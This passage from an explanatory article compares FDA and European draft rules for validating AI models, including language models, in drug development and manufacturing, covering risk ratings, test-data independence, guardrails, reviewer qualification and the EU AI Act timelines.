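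The first two rows of this table are the FDA's own hypothetical examples. The others apply the same method to the exposure limit.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| A camera system checks the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
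| The assistant alone extracts all 1,000 doses | High | High | High |
| Toxicologists extract every dose themselves, and the assistant serves as a second reader | Low | High | Medium |
| The assistant suggests the order in which toxicologists read all the reports | Low | Low | Low |

Measuring a sample of vials is useful because it shows whether the machine is filling a whole batch badly. Checking a sample of reports would do much less to protect the exposure limit, which depends on one value in report 412. If toxicologists reread 100 reports at random, they have only a 10% chance of picking that one. An authority that copied the vial example and rated the assistant's influence as low would underestimate the risk.

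The ratings also depend on how the question is worded. The assistant may do exactly the same work to answer "What dose does table 6 give?" and "What dose is safe for workers?", but a wrong answer sounds harmless only for the first. The FDA urges companies to discuss the risk rating with it early, which gives its staff a chance to object to a question that is too narrow.

### The evidence behind a rating

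The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for a long list of details, including the model's architecture and parameters, how the developers trained it, and which data they used. Test data have to be independent of the development data, and every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person works with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together.

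The draft doesn't require identical outputs. It mentions repeatability studies as a way to measure how uncertain a model's outputs are, so a company could run the assistant ten times on each test report and include the variation in its evidence. The company would still have trouble with other items on the list, such as the dataset the developers used for pre-training, which the customer of a hosted language model usually can't find out. The words "as applicable" leave room for negotiation, but for a high-risk use the FDA's approach might be nearly as restrictive as a ban.

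It is also less predictable. The draft says that pass marks should be stricter for riskier models but gives no figures. A company can't tell from the text whether an error rate of 1% would be good enough for its use, so it has to ask.

### What the European draft would allow

The six-page European text would become an annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) working group of inspectors from the EU's national authorities wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The annex would also apply to companies elsewhere that export medicines to the EU.

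PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, which don't learn during use, and requires them to be deterministic. A camera system that accepts or rejects vials could meet both conditions. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may be used in non-critical applications if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

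Models that qualify would have to meet these conditions, among others:

| Subject | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | An expert in the process sets them before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces |
| Test data | Nobody has used them in development; access is restricted and logged; a record shows when and how often someone has used them |
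| Explanation | The system records which features of the input contributed to each decision in the test, and people review whether those features are relevant |
| Confidence | The system logs a confidence score for each result; if the score is very low, the company considers having the model answer "undecided" |
| Change control | The company evaluates every change to the model, the system or the process, and justifies any decision not to retest |
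| Operators | If people make the final decision and the model has had less testing, the company monitors their training and consistency as it would for any manual process |

The inspectors present the exclusion of language models as following from the rule on determinism, but that reason doesn't apply to every language model. An operator can make a large open model's outputs repeatable, as Thinking Machines Lab did. If a company ran such a model itself with frozen weights, the model could meet both conditions and would still be excluded by name.

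### Could a hosted language model meet these conditions?

Brian Drapeau, a consultant who advises drug makers on AI and staff qualification, argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that several of the conditions are hard to apply to language models even if the ban is dropped.

The draft accepts test data collected after training has finished, so a company can test a model on batch records written after the model's release. Drapeau therefore goes too far when he says that the independence of test data can't be proved because a customer can't inspect what the vendor trained the model on. Using later data won't work for 1,000 old toxicology reports, although reports that never left a manufacturer's archive are unlikely to be in the training text. Drapeau doesn't discuss a further problem with hosted models. When testers set data aside from a larger pool, the draft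 forbids copies outside a protected store, but every test on a hosted model sends the documents to the vendor's servers. The company would need a contract that stops the vendor from keeping the documents or training on them.

The draft suggests explanation methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to a result, and LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single prediction. They work reasonably well when the input is a short list of measurements. A language model can write an explanation, but Drapeau points out that the explanation may not describe the model's computation. The assessor's best substitute is to change the dose in a copy of the report and run the assistant again. This comes close to serving the clause's purpose, but she could hardly do it for every report.

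The wording on confidence only requires a company to consider an "undecided" result. Drapeau objects that this relies on the model reporting lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Some models do this much better than others. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, a 90% confidence threshold would have flagged none of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, right or wrong.

Change control is the hardest condition for a company to meet when it uses a vendor's model, because the company can't evaluate a change that the vendor hasn't announced. Using a fixed version of the model, or running its own copy of an open model, would help.

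Every kind of model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured how often their own staff make mistakes. This requirement may be less strict than people expect. If toxicologists working alone extracted 85% of doses correctly, an assistant that got 98% right would easily pass, but its list of 1,000 values would still contain about 20 errors.

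### What reviewers can't see one case at a time

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a tool that a drug manufacturer used to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedure. Its author, Sachin Bhandari, advised the company as a consultant. The company's quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the team compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one packaging site as medium or low, including some that should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low score when it didn't find them.

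Two conditions in the draft might have prevented this. Under them, companies should divide the test data into subgroups, for example by geographical site, and people should review the features that drive the results. Approving each rating individually did not prevent it. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

According to Bhandari, the clauses on operators let a company test the model less if it monitors the operators more. This doesn't apply to language models in critical uses, because the draft excludes them. The draft also doesn't specify how many errors an operator has to catch. American companies face a similar gap. After the FDA's warning letter of April 2026, National Law Review asked whether a more reliable tool should need less review. It argued that without an answer, quality staff have every reason to keep reviewing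 as much as before, since they could be held responsible for a violation.

### Europe reconsiders

The consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting in February 2026, trade associations asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators said they had no position yet and would pass the request on.

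They then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the event page, says that responses to the consultation had suggested support for enabling generative AI, and that the agency wanted expert advice on guardrails, the checks and limits that a company puts around a model. The first day was open, and on the second the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private. Some of the questions to the experts were these:

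- How far can guardrails reliably prevent, detect or contain hallucinations and fabricated data?
- What validation data, stress tests and analyses of failures would justify relying on them?
- How do guardrails stay effective when the model underneath changes?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough?
- When does the effort become so disproportionate that a company shouldn't use such a system at all?

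These are good questions, and the last two show that the agency hadn't decided to drop the exclusion. However, EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists people from three industry bodies as the leads for all six topics, so the open session may not be a neutral survey of expert opinion, even though academics and regulators were also invited.

The agency expects the workshop to produce a report. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for giving the European Commission a final text, and the group's last scheduled meeting of the year is on 25 and 26 November. According to Pharmaceutical Online, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, so the exclusion is not yet in force but has not been withdrawn.

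The American draft has made little progress either. In June 2026, the FDA's page for it was still labeled "Not for implementation". A final version may well say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", as US agencies now do.

### The case for excluding probabilistic models

Drapeau explains that validation tests are evidence about a system's later outputs only if the system is still sufficiently like the one that was tested. An inspector can check this in an afternoon for a frozen, deterministic model by running the same input again and comparing version numbers, but a company using a hosted language model may not know that anything has changed.

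Language models' errors are also hard to spot. In one of its questions, EMA describes high-risk areas where deficiencies are difficult to detect and do patients great harm, and a fluent but wrong sentence in a batch record fits that description. With a clear prohibition, inspectors don't have to judge whether each factory's guardrails are good enough. Manufacturers need not lose much where a simpler model can do the job, and they could still use language models for everything that isn't critical.

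ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, objects that the draft never explains what "direct impact" means, although the whole scope depends on it. The exclusion depends on how a model works rather than on how often it is wrong. A language model with an error rate of 1% could not qualify for a task on which a deterministic model with an error rate of 5% could, if the staff replaced by the deterministic model had been no better.

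### The case for guardrails

ISPE wants to allow language models in critical uses wherever a company can justify them through risk management. Its best argument comes from the regulators' own guideline on risk management, whose revision EMA led. Under that guideline, the formality of risk management is a matter of degree, and dividing all uses into critical and non-critical doesn't reflect this. ISPE would prefer graduated levels of risk and cites the FDA's model as an example. A graduated scheme would let a company use a language model to draft a batch record that two people then check line by line, while keeping the model out of the decision to release the batch.

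The proposal is weaker on evidence. ISPE suggests measuring generative models by their Brier scores, the relevance and coherence of their outputs, and their uncertainty. A Brier score is useful, but an answer can be relevant and coherent and still give the wrong dose. ISPE would also delete most of the detail on keeping test data independent, and have automatic monitoring direct reviewers to anomalies instead of having them routinely review every output. Each of these changes may be defensible for a simple classifier, but together they would allow a less predictable kind of model while loosening the controls on it.

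Guardrails also need testing, which is slow because errors are rare. Suppose a vendor claims that its guardrail catches at least 95% of a model's errors. To support this claim with 95% confidence, testers need 59 errors, and the guardrail must catch all of them. If the model errs in 2% of cases, they have to examine about 2,950 outputs to find that many. They could plant errors to save time, but they would have to consider retesting whenever the model changes.

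### Qualifying the person and the system together

Drapeau proposes that drug makers qualify a specific person to use a specific version of a specific system for a specific task, instead of asking whether a language model can be validated. The company would have to reassess the qualification if the person, system, version or task changed. Drug makers already rely on people, who, like language models, give different answers on different days, and they manage this by training staff for particular tasks and monitoring their work.

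He bases his approach on the media fill, a test in which staff at a sterile factory carry out the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. The room, the equipment and the people pass or fail together. For an AI system, the company would test whether a reviewer can spot an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a problem, or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A criterion such as "understands AI risk" cannot be tested. The company must first show that the system can do the task, because qualification cannot make up for a badly chosen one. Finding earlier deviations that resemble a new one is much less demanding than determining its cause.

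This is a sensible proposal. It is close to the FDA's request to test the person and the model as a team, and it makes the European clauses on operators more concrete. The comparison with a media fill is limited, though, because bacteria growing in the nutrient liquid make a failure visible, whereas a mistake that a reviewer misses stays invisible unless somebody planted it. Drapeau concedes that reviewers must catch failures they can't necessarily see, and that automation bias makes this harder.

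Qualifying reviewers for each task and model version could also be expensive. Ten reviewers covering three tasks and four model versions a year would need 120 qualifications a year. If each qualification required finding 59 planted errors without a miss, the company would need 7,080 planted errors, and a reviewer who catches 98% of errors would still fail about seven times out of ten. A company would probably accept a looser standard or change models less often.

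### Judging by performance alone

The last position, published in May 2026 under the name "open-box fallacy", is that regulators should authorise a system on verified performance without requiring an understanding of how it works inside. There are good arguments for it. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium because trials have shown that it stabilises mood, although nobody fully understands how. A toxicologist can't fully explain her own judgement either. And if a model's written explanation may be unfaithful, requiring one could make people more confident without making the system safer.

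The FDA's draft is closer to this view than the European draft is. The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and asks companies to disclose their methods and test results. The European inspectors want to know which features contributed to each decision.

However, a test covers only cases like those in the test. The tool for rating deviations might well have passed a large trial at the sterile factory, but someone who knew that it depended on the word "sterile" could have predicted its failure in packaging. A hosted model may also change from one year to the next, whereas lithium does not. Performance alone is therefore a reasonable basis for using a fixed version on a narrow task with a steady supply of similar documents, provided that the company keeps testing. For anything that changes often, some insight into how the system works can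 reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

### Joint principles and the AI Act

EMA and the FDA do agree on more general principles, and in January 2026 they jointly published ten for good AI practice in drug development. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish summary, says the principles aren't binding and include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach, documentation of data, and management over the whole life cycle. They don't settle the dispute over language models, because both the FDA's matrix and the European exclusion can be described as risk-based. The agencies are also working on a common glossary, according to EMA (2026).

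Industry wants more practical help, such as templates and worked examples. Regulators replied, according to EMA's notes of the February meeting, that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that responsibility stays with the companies. Different rules apply to medical devices. The FDA's drug guidance doesn't address when a model counts as a device, and the agency published a separate paper on generative AI devices in August 2026.

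The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems to log events automatically, and so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. They must also state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, and it doesn't require deterministic outputs.

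An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An assistant that extracts doses from toxicology reports probably belongs to neither group, in which case the assessor's authority would have to set its own conditions for using it.
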